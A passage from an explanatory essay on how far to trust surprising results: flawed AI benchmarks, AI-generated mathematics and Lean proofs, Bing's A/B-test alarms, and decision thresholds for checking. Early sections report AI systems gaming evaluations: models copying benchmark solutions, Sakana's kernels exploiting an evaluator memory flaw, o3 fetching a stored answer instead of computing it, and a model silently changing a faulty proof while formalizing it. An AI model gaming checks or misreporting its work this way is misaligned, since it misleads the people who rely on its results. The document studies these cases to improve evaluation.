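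The leading model must have passed many broken tasks, because it scored 80.3 per cent on the benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so it had passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 were broken, as the engineers counted, it had passed at least 105. It could have done so through lax tests, lucky guesses, memory or copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Because the flaws lowered some scores and raised others, no fixed correction would make the scores accurate.

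*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer's independent audit of the entire set, reports that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, because OpenAI also counts tasks with lax tests. The programmer had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

### Errors in FrontierMath

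FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems published by the research organization Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The score depends on the wording of the problem and the answer key, since there are no software tests that could be faulty.

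Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The list of changes shows 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of the original 350. Of the 50 hardest problems, Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven.

All the evidence about how the errors were found is second-hand. Tech Jack Solutions says a systematic, AI-assisted review found them. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* describes an internal audit in which people reviewed every flagged problem, and says earlier estimates put the error rate between 7 and 10 per cent. It also says the errors made problems ambiguous or impossible to answer correctly.

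The old version of FrontierMath probably marked some correct answers wrong. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Errors in an answer key mostly hurt good models, because correct answers lose the point and wrong answers earn it only if they happen to match the error.

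But scores could have risen simply because Epoch removed problems. Suppose a model answered 20 of the 50 hardest problems correctly, and none of those 20 were among the seven that Epoch removed. Its score would rise from 40 to 46.5 per cent even if every remaining answer were marked as before. Clearer wording could also help a model solve a problem it had previously misunderstood. To count the false rejections, Epoch would need to compare the models' old answers with the corrected key on the problems whose wording did not change.

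### Fake speed-ups in GPU code

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). It turned programs written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into small GPU programs called kernels. Sakana claimed these ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code.

Outsiders could not reproduce the results. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that a flaw in the evaluator had let them bypass the correctness check. Sakana had confirmed this by 24 February. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), it said that the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The flaw affected a number of kernels, but not necessarily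 all.

A fake speed-up can also pass a correctness check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast kernel. The evaluator had already calculated the correct answer to check the kernel's against. o3's code searched the running program for that stored answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. Comparing answers could not expose the trick, because the returned answer was correct. Running the kernel separately, with new inputs and no access to a stored answer, would have exposed it.

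Such tricks were common in some tests. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 reward hacked in 30.4 per cent of runs. This figure covers only one model and one set of tasks, so it isn't the rate for GPU code in general.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a larger-scale way to look for the problem in GPU code. The researchers let AI agents improve programs using one set of tasks, then measured the programs on another set hidden from the agents. If a program gets faster only on the visible tasks, its improvement is not real. They applied this test to thousands of runs by three models, on GPU kernels and other algorithms.

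### How many answers to Erdős's problems survived review

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found correct solutions that he had missed. OpenAI's staff had mistaken these for new discoveries.

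Two months later, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its Gemini-based mathematics agent, on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to Aletheia's answers at each stage.

| Stage | Number left | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 | – |
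| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the problem that Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Aletheia's verifier read the proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant fields, then quickly narrowed the answers to 27 for experts to study more closely. Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though the verifier had passed them.

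Another 50 answers were valid proofs that resemble exploits, since they satisfied the written problem but not what Erdős had intended. Aletheia had not received the website's definitions, so it often took a technical term in a different sense, which commonly made the problem trivial. In other cases, the written problem was faulty. Aletheia solved problem 75 exactly as Erdős had published it, but outside experts said that his wording was wrong.

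Finding out whether a solution was new took longer than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions to the same problems. Problem 1089, for example, had already been answered in a passing remark from 1981. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, counts five. Feng and colleagues later reduced the count to four and say that none of these would justify a research paper by itself.

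The base rate therefore depends on what counts as genuine. Of the answers that passed the AI verifier, 31.5 per cent were valid proofs of some reading of the problem, 6.5 per cent answered the intended problem, and 2 per cent were new results. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because some of the 13 were existing solutions and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

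The study also can't show how many good answers were lost. For 488 of the problems, Aletheia produced no answer that its verifier rated as promising, and the team did not have enough experts to review everything. Even expert marking was not completely reliable. Five mathematicians graded the first answer to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth thought that one step needed more proof, and the five still disagreed after discussing it. The paper uses an answer from another run instead.

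Aletheia did much better when mathematicians chose the questions from their own work. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research as a test called First Proof. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), most assessors accepted Aletheia's answers to six, and experts judged an internal OpenAI model correct on about five. With only ten questions, that difference means little. But both results are far above 6.5 per cent, probably in part because the mathematicians had stated precisely what they wanted.

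### What a check in Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small, trusted part of the software called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The kernel doesn't depend on the AI model's judgement, so it is a much more independent check than a second model reading the proof.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that required a formal proof of every solution. The researchers selected 68 open Erdős problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, and allowed $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (2.9 per cent), and four other models solved none. This percentage is the share of problems solved, whereas Aletheia's 6.5 per cent is the share of graded answers that were right. A low success rate does little harm here because the kernel rejects invalid proofs without using an expert's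 time.

A formal check would have caught the logical errors in Aletheia's 137 flawed answers. It could not have caught the 50 answers that misread the problem, since a formal proof based on the same misreading would also be valid. It also can't show whether someone published the result decades ago. Feng and colleagues add that little of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits what a model can build on.

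Lean can also accept a theorem when the accompanying written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, which factorizes the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this equals −1, but *p*(0) is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. It silently used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is never negative in that range because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is at least zero. Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

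They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper claimed a solution that breaks down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In one lemma, the written version needs information about four more derivatives of a function than it controls in the result, while the Lean version needs five more. Lean therefore checked a weaker lemma than the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code can't show that OpenAI's written proof is right, which matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma. They do not say that the proof is wrong.

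A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has less to check. The formal statement must match the intended one, and the code must not add assumptions or use Lean's `sorry` command, which marks a step as unproved and lets the program continue. Formalizing and verifying a solution can be fairly quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it.

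In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. Liu says Alpöge released it as a Lean file, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with only a short explanatory note. If the file passes a full check and states the hypothesis correctly, mathematicians will know the hypothesis is true before most of them understand why.

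### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an early version of Astra, each with a formal proof, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts by another internal model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

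The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument in one, and that the other two relied on its construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

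Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but that 0.4 per cent is not an error rate, because people had had only a day to read them. Liu and colleagues built OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent suggests possible errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. It found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven preprints all claimed progress on central problems, so they may not be typical of the release.

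Liu also reports how well AI checkers avoid both accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones. Each method could reject at most 5 per cent of the valid proofs, and the table shows how many of the invalid ones it caught within that limit.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 35.9% |
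| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judge could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. Even the best method missed more than a third of the invalid research proofs. These experiments used a deliberately weak model, while the program that checked OpenAI's preprints used a much stronger one. The experiments also had only 35 valid research proofs, so the limit allowed one false rejection.

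More reviews do not help much if they all miss the same errors. Liu and two colleagues put an early draft of a number-theory proof through twelve rounds of checking by three leading AI systems, which found no error, but OSVerify then found one. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose which cases to report, so outside tests would be stronger evidence of how often this happens.

Mathematicians have so far judged only a small part of the October release. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

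Poor writing could also lead readers to reject correct results. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting most such emails would be sensible, but a Lean proof would give him a reason to keep reading.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Other mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem the model can handle. To learn how often its claimed solutions are right, they would still have to check a random sample of the manuscripts that have no formal proof.

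## Bing's alarm for results too good to be true

Microsoft records both failures and successes when it tests changes to its search engine, Bing, so its staff can estimate how often a surprising result is right. Readers of OpenAI's manuscripts cannot yet do this. Bing also has an automatic alarm for changes that seem to be doing too well.

### How Bing selects changes

An A/B test compares two versions of a website. Software randomly assigns each user to the current version (the control) or the changed one (the treatment), records what users do, and compares the averages. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. A difference too large to be luck must come from the change or from a fault in the test.

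People think of the changes that Bing tests, whereas AlphaGo and MELVIN generated their own candidates. But like other optimizers, Bing keeps changes according to their score, and it tests later ideas against the improved version. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, lists "fitness function" among the names for the score and reports that Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year. Only about 10 to 20 per cent produce positive results, according to *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017). Ron Kohavi, who co-wrote both, headed experimentation at Microsoft.

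### The headline that earned too much

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of Bing's advertisements by adding the text from the line below. Program managers gave the idea a low priority, and it stayed among hundreds of others for more than six months. Then an engineer saw that it would be easy to code and started a test. Within hours, the new headlines were earning so much that they triggered a "revenue-too-high" alert.

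The alert was reasonable, because such readings usually mean a serious bug. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that the software may record the same revenue twice, or the page may be so broken that only the advertisements appear. This time revenue really had risen by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. That figure agrees with *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, a 2013 paper on Bing's testing system, which puts 1 per cent of revenue at $10 million a year.

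In slides for an October talk, Kohavi (2014) says that a low priority delayed one small change by six months, "a prioritization mistake that cost $50M". He doesn't name the change, but it took days to develop and raised annual revenue by about $100 million, so it was almost certainly the headlines. The delay came before the test, when managers had misjudged the idea and there was no suspicious result to doubt. The accounts mention no loss from the alarm itself, but they also don't say how long the investigation took or what it involved.

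Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period. Repetition makes luck an unlikely explanation and shows whether the effect fades as users get used to the change, but it would not expose double counting. The company's accounts offer a more independent check. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) quotes Microsoft's October 2013 announcement that search advertising revenue had grown by 47 per cent. It attributes a significant part of this growth to two confidential changes worth about $100 million a year each, and the headline change was probably one of them. Other things also contributed, so the accounts support a large gain but do not confirm the 12 per cent.

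The alarm prompted people to investigate the result. If the alarm had discarded it automatically, as the filter in the CloudCast experiments discarded high scores, Microsoft would have lost what Kohavi and Thomke call the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

### The bug that raised queries and revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes another Bing experiment, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent, and revenue per user rose by over 30 per cent.

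Both figures rose because the results were bad. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, which added queries. The ads hadn't got worse, so they became more relevant compared with the ordinary results, and people clicked on them more.

Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all internet searches and more revenue per search, so the bug appeared to serve their goals. To explain why it did not, Kohavi and colleagues divide the number of queries in a month into three factors:

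queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Poor results, during the test | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 22,770 |
| Poor results, a year later | 700 | 8 | 2.3 | 12,880 |

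During the test, queries rise by 14 per cent. A year later they are 36 per cent below the original level, because many people have switched to another search engine. A short test can't show the loss of users, because its design fixes the number of people in each group.

The faulty version therefore exploited both measures, although nobody had intended it to. An optimizer that selected for revenue alone would have chosen it over the longer headlines, because it raised revenue by 30 per cent and they raised it by 12.

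Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall score, because satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session is harder to interpret, since it can fall because people found the answer quickly or because they gave up. The longer headlines did not significantly harm the main measures of user experience. This is the best evidence that they were not an exploit like the bug, but it is not conclusive, because Kohavi and colleagues concede that even Bing has too few users to measure small changes in sessions per user precisely.

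### Twyman's law

In a 2014 paper, Kohavi and colleagues observe that people look for faults when their new feature does badly and celebrate when it does well. To correct this habit, they cite Twyman's law: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong!"

Several surprising results came from changes in measurement rather than in users' behaviour. One team added code that slowed Bing's results page slightly, yet recorded clicks went up because the delay gave browsers more time to report clicks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. On Microsoft's MSN site, a new system for suggesting search terms seemed to send far more searches to Bing, but it was issuing two searches whenever someone chose a suggestion.

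A result can also look too bad to be true. Microsoft's Office Online team redesigned a sales page and found that clicks on its purchase links fell by 64 per cent. The new page displayed the price, so fewer people clicked, but those who did were much more likely to buy. To match the old page's sales, the new one needed about 2.8 times as many purchases per click (1 divided by 0.36). The paper doesn't report whether it reached that rate, but a team that judged the page by clicks alone might have rejected a better page.

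Luck can also produce impressive results. A common standard calls a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce one so extreme at most 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that a test detects 80 per cent of real improvements. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if one idea in three is good, a significant result is real 89 per cent of the time. If only one in 500 is good, which is their rough estimate for cheap breakthroughs at Bing, the figure is

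(0.8 × 0.002) / (0.8 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) = 3.1 per cent

By the same arithmetic, a second significant result from a new group of users raises the probability to 34 per cent, and a third raises it to 89 per cent.

Repeating a test confirmed another odd result at Bing. In 2013, slightly darker blues and greens in the titles and a slightly lighter black in the captions appeared to help people find what they wanted more often and faster. The differences were barely visible, and design experts were among those who doubted the result. Microsoft repeated the test on 32 million users, got similar results, and estimated that the new colours would add more than $10 million a year.

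A published finding that rounding the corners of items on a website increased the click rate by 55 per cent also failed to replicate. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, doubted it because the original test had only 919 visits and, in their experience, improvements rarely exceed 2 or 3 per cent. They ran three tests with more than seven million users in total and found gains of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of them clearly different from zero.

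They add that if a test as large as their biggest had shown a 55 per cent gain, they would have believed it even if they had given it a one-in-a-million chance beforehand. A test that large would rule out luck but not a bug. The paper describes one such bug at the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia. Rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to cause a 15 per cent drop, which the staff thought implausibly large. A statistician found that a fault had distorted how the system assigned users to the groups or recorded their data.

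### Calculating an alarm level from past tests

To explain Twyman's law, Kohavi and colleagues assumed in a 2014 paper that changes in sessions per user follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per cent. A gain of 2 per cent would then be eight standard deviations from the centre, with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so they would look for a bug.

That probability doesn't tell an engineer where to set the alarm, because it leaves out how often bugs produce such readings. Suppose that 1 per cent of tests have a bug, and that the readings from those tests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. (Both figures are invented.) For a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the share of readings in a narrow band of width *w* around a value *x* is approximately

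*w* / (*s*√(2π)) × e^(−*x*²/2*s*²)

The next table uses this formula to count readings within 0.005 percentage points of each gain in ten million tests. Microsoft now runs 100,000 tests a year, according to the 2026 paper, so ten million would take about a century. "Valid" means no bug caused the reading, though luck may have contributed.

| Gain in sessions per user | Valid readings | Readings caused by bugs | Share that are valid |
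|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21,380 | 79 | 99.6% |
| 1.0% | 53 | 78 | 40% |
| 1.5% | 0.002 | 76 | 0.003% |
| 2.0% | 0.000000002 | 74 | practically zero |

The effects of the bugs vary so widely that they produce almost the same number of readings at every level in the table, while the number of valid readings falls almost to zero between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. So a gain of 0.5 per cent is almost surely valid, but a gain of 1.5 per cent almost never is.

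A reading of about 0.98 per cent is equally likely to be valid or a bug, so it is a natural place to set the alarm if a false alarm is as bad as a missed bug. Getting the bug rate wrong would barely move this point. It would fall to 0.81 per cent if 10 per cent of tests had bugs, and rise to 1.11 per cent if only 0.1 per cent did.

### If large real effects are more common

The calculation is much more sensitive to the shape of the curve. A bell curve has thin tails, so results far from the centre are extremely rare. Bing's revenue does not seem to follow one. Successful experiments there usually improve key measures by 0.1 to 1 per cent, so a standard deviation of 1 per cent is generous. On a bell curve of that width, a gain of 10 per cent or more should occur about once in 10²³ tests. The slides for Kohavi and colleagues' 2014 paper mention two such gains.

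In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) study what a company should do if rare, unpredictable successes account for most of its gains. In a 2018 version of the paper, they fitted Student's *t*-distribution to about 1,505 Bing experiments. The tails of this curve get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. They estimated this parameter to be between 1 and 2, which implies an infinite variance, so counting standard deviations from the centre no longer makes sense.

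*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the method, uses a t-distribution with 1.31 degrees of freedom. Far from the centre of that curve, gains above 2 per cent are only about 2.5 times rarer than gains above 1 per cent, compared with about 50 billion times rarer on the bell curve for sessions per user.

The following table repeats the alarm calculation with the same bugs, but gives the valid readings this fat-tailed shape. The shape's width is set so that half the valid readings still lie within 0.17 percentage points of zero, which keeps typical results the same.

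| Gain in sessions per user | Valid readings | Readings caused by bugs | Share that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20,360 | 79 | 99.6% |
| 1.0% | 4,730 | 78 | 98% |
| 1.5% | 1,910 | 76 | 96% |
| 2.0% | 990 | 74 | 93% |

An engineer would read a 0.5 per cent gain the same way under either curve, but a 2 per cent gain is almost certainly a bug under one and probably a success under the other. Ordinary results can't show which curve is right, because the two differ mainly in the rare extremes.

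This version is probably too optimistic. It implies that one test in 65 gives a valid gain of more than 2 per cent in sessions per user, whereas Kohavi and colleagues say that few experiments improve that measure significantly. The curve in the 2019 overview is much narrower in the middle. With that curve and the same bugs, a 1 per cent gain would be valid about 22 per cent of the time and a 2 per cent gain about 6 per cent. These figures are rough, because the overview says only that its data are improvements in "a key metric". But even a 6 per cent chance may justify an investigation, whereas under the bell curve the chance would be about one in 37 billion.

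Azevedo and colleagues were trying to separate real effects from luck, and their method doesn't look for bugs. With a bell curve, the best estimate of the true effect is

*B* × reading + (1 − *B*) × average effect, where *B* = τ² / (τ² + *v*)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and *v* is the variance of the measurement error. With the overview's figures for Bing, *B* is about 0.4, so a reading of 0.15 per cent becomes an estimate of about 0.06 per cent. With the fat-tailed curve, the estimate is about 0.14 per cent, because a real outlier is more likely than such a large chance error. If double counting produced the same reading, the formula would treat that as a real outlier too. Any unnoticed bugs in the original data would also make the tails look fatter than they are.

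One curve may not fit every kind of experiment. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) notes that the assumption of a common distribution often fails in practice. A new advertisement layout can plausibly change revenue more than a new shade of blue, so a gain that is credible for the layout may warrant an alarm for the colour.

Fat tails also mean that discarding an idea before testing it risks losing a very large gain. In the 2018 version, Azevedo and colleagues recommend that Bing test more ideas with fewer users each, since even a small test can detect a gain that large. They say Bing could run 20 per cent more experiments if it stopped screening out ideas beforehand.

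## How to set the threshold for suspicion

If a false alarm does as much harm as a missed bug, Bing's alarm should be set at the level where a reading is equally likely to be valid or a bug. For most teams, one mistake is worse than the other. Deleting a discovery can lose everything it would have earned, while accepting a worthless change to a website may lose only a few days' sales before someone removes it. Wrongly accepting a new bridge design would be far worse. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty, can be used to calculate a suspicion threshold from these losses.

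### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a surprising result is genuine, *R* the loss from rejecting a genuine result, and *A* the loss from accepting a spurious one. A spurious result is any result that isn't genuine, whether it is an exploit, a plain error or lucky noise.

Rejecting the result does harm only if it is genuine, so the average loss is *pR*. Accepting it does harm only if it is spurious, so the average loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which rearranges to

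*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose *R* is 100 and *A* is 20 (both figures are invented). The threshold is then 20/120, or about 17 per cent. A team that has to decide at once should therefore accept a result with a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, even though four out of five such results are worthless.

Doctors often act on low probabilities for the same reason. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a radiologist who orders further examinations whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5 per cent. By the formula, this treats a missed cancer as 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the paper's illustration, lowering the threshold to 2 per cent raises the number of cancers found from 80 to 95 in every 100, but also raises false alarms from 20 to 50 in every 100 healthy women.

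A team can easily count a missed opportunity twice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends measuring every gain and loss from the situation just before the decision. In the example, rejecting a result then counts as 0, accepting a genuine one as a gain of 100, and accepting a spurious one as a loss of 20, so the threshold is still 17 per cent. If the team counted both a gain of 100 for each discovery it accepted and a loss of 100 for each one it rejected, the threshold would wrongly fall to 20/220, or 9 per cent.

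### From a base rate to a probability

To estimate *p*, a team combines the base rate with the evidence about the particular result. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A base rate of 6 per cent, close to the share of Aletheia's graded answers that solved the problem Erdős meant, gives odds of 6/94, or 0.064. Evidence changes the odds as follows:

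new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often genuine results produce that evidence than spurious ones do. If *b* is the base rate, the team should accept when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*A* / *R*)

With a base rate of 6 per cent and the losses above, the right-hand side is 15.7 × 0.2, or about 3.1, so the evidence must be at least about 3.1 times as common among genuine results as among spurious ones.

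Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for signal detection theory, the study of picking out electronic signals from noise. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, connect it with the general framework for such decisions that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1942, and with the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that scientists need more certainty when a mistake would be more serious. For example, Rudner thought they should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

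Kaivanto and Steel add that philosophers who discuss this argument have largely ignored base rates. They illustrate the effect with tuberculosis tests, using a 1971 estimate that a false alarm is 1/400 as bad as a missed case. In the United States, where they put the rate of disease at 0.05 per cent, a doctor should require a likelihood ratio of at least 5. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the rate was 0.87 per cent in 2009, a ratio of 0.28 is enough, so a doctor there should act even on a reading that is three times as common among healthy people as among patients. The comparison assumes that mistakes are equally bad in both places.

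### What a check is worth

A team that can investigate has a third option. Suppose a check costs 1, passes 95 per cent of genuine results and also passes 5 per cent of spurious ones. At a base rate of 6 per cent, checking every result and accepting those that pass costs an average of

1 + (0.06 × 0.05 × 100) + (0.94 × 0.05 × 20) = 1 + 0.3 + 0.94 = 2.24

The 0.3 comes from genuine results that fail the check, and the 0.94 comes from spurious results that pass it. The table compares this with deciding without the check, and repeats the calculation for a source whose surprising results are genuine half the time.

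| | Base rate 6% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of rejecting everything | 6 | 50 |
| Average cost of accepting everything | 18.8 | 10 |
| Average cost of checking once | 2.24 | 4 |
| Probability of being genuine after a failed check | 0.3% | 5% |
| Probability after one pass | 55% | 95% |
| Probability after two independent passes | 96% | 99.7% |

Each pass multiplies the odds that the result is genuine by 0.95/0.05, or 19. At the lower base rate, the first pass raises the odds from 0.064 to about 1.2, a probability of 55 per cent. This is well above the 17 per cent threshold, so if no other check is available, the team should accept the result despite a 45 per cent chance that it is spurious.

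Without a check, the team should reject everything from the first source and accept everything from the second. Checking is better than either policy because it removes 95 per cent of the loss from each kind of mistake and adds little loss of its own. A laboratory that adopts another laboratory's check can reuse the likelihood ratio of 19, but it must start from its own base rate. Elkan proves the general version of this adjustment, which requires that genuine results look the same in both laboratories and that spurious results do too.

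### When to decide without checking

Checking is a waste if the answer is already clear enough. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them.

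The same reasoning applies to surprising results. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *s* the share of genuine results it passes, and *f* the share of spurious results it passes. Checking beats rejecting at once if *p* is above

(*c* + *fA*) / (*sR* + *fA*)

and beats accepting at once if *p* is below

((1 − *f*)*A* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)*A* + (1 − *s*)*R*)

The next table applies these formulas to the example at different prices.

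| Cost of the check | Reject unchecked below | Accept unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 75% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 58% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 38% |
| 15 or more | 17% | 17% |

With a base rate of 6 per cent, the team should reject a result without checking it if the check's price is above 4.76. At a price of 15, the two thresholds meet and the check isn't worth running for any result.

These ranges may be too narrow if the check produces a score rather than a pass or fail. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cut-off for such a score depends on how likely the disease was before the test. He shows that treating the cut-off as fixed leads doctors to test too little. An engineer could likewise require a higher score from a doubtful design than from a promising one, which makes the check useful over a wider range.

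When the queue is long, each check delays another. If reviewers can check only some results, they should start with those closest to the 17 per cent threshold. On a scale where doing a check counts as a loss of 1, checking a result at the threshold avoids an average loss of 14, compared with 3.8 for a result at 6 per cent and 6 for one at 50 per cent.

Delay weakens the case for checking more when a result is promising. At 6 per cent, the alternative to waiting is rejection, so checking is worthwhile unless the wait destroys about 66 of a discovery's 100 units of value. At 50 per cent, the alternative is immediate use, and losing 13 units to the wait is enough to make checking the worse choice.

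### Which check to run first

A team can decide after each check whether to run another. In the example, a result that has passed one check has a 55 per cent chance of being genuine. Accepting it at that point would cost 9.0 on average, but running another independent check first lowers this to 4.2, including the cost of the check. After a second pass, accepting the result would cost 0.8 on average, less than a third check would, so the team should stop checking.

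If a result passes the first check but fails the second, the two outcomes cancel and the probability that it is genuine returns to 6 per cent. Another check is then worthwhile if the team has an independent one. If a result fails the first check, the team should reject it without checking again, because only one such result in 300 is genuine. Following these rules costs 1.52 per result, compared with 2.24 for a single check.

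Wald developed this approach during the Second World War. His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first sets an acceptable risk for each mistake and, in the best-known version, then updates the likelihood ratio after every observation, stopping when it crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

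Their theorem is about repeated observations of the same kind, while engineers usually have several checks with different prices. If a result must pass two checks and a failure ends the process, the better order is the one with the lower average bill. Suppose that a quick look at the design costs 1 and rejects 10 per cent of results, and a full test costs 3 and rejects 90 per cent:

- Quick look first: 1 + (0.9 × 3) = 3.7
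- Full test first: 3 + (0.1 × 1) = 3.1

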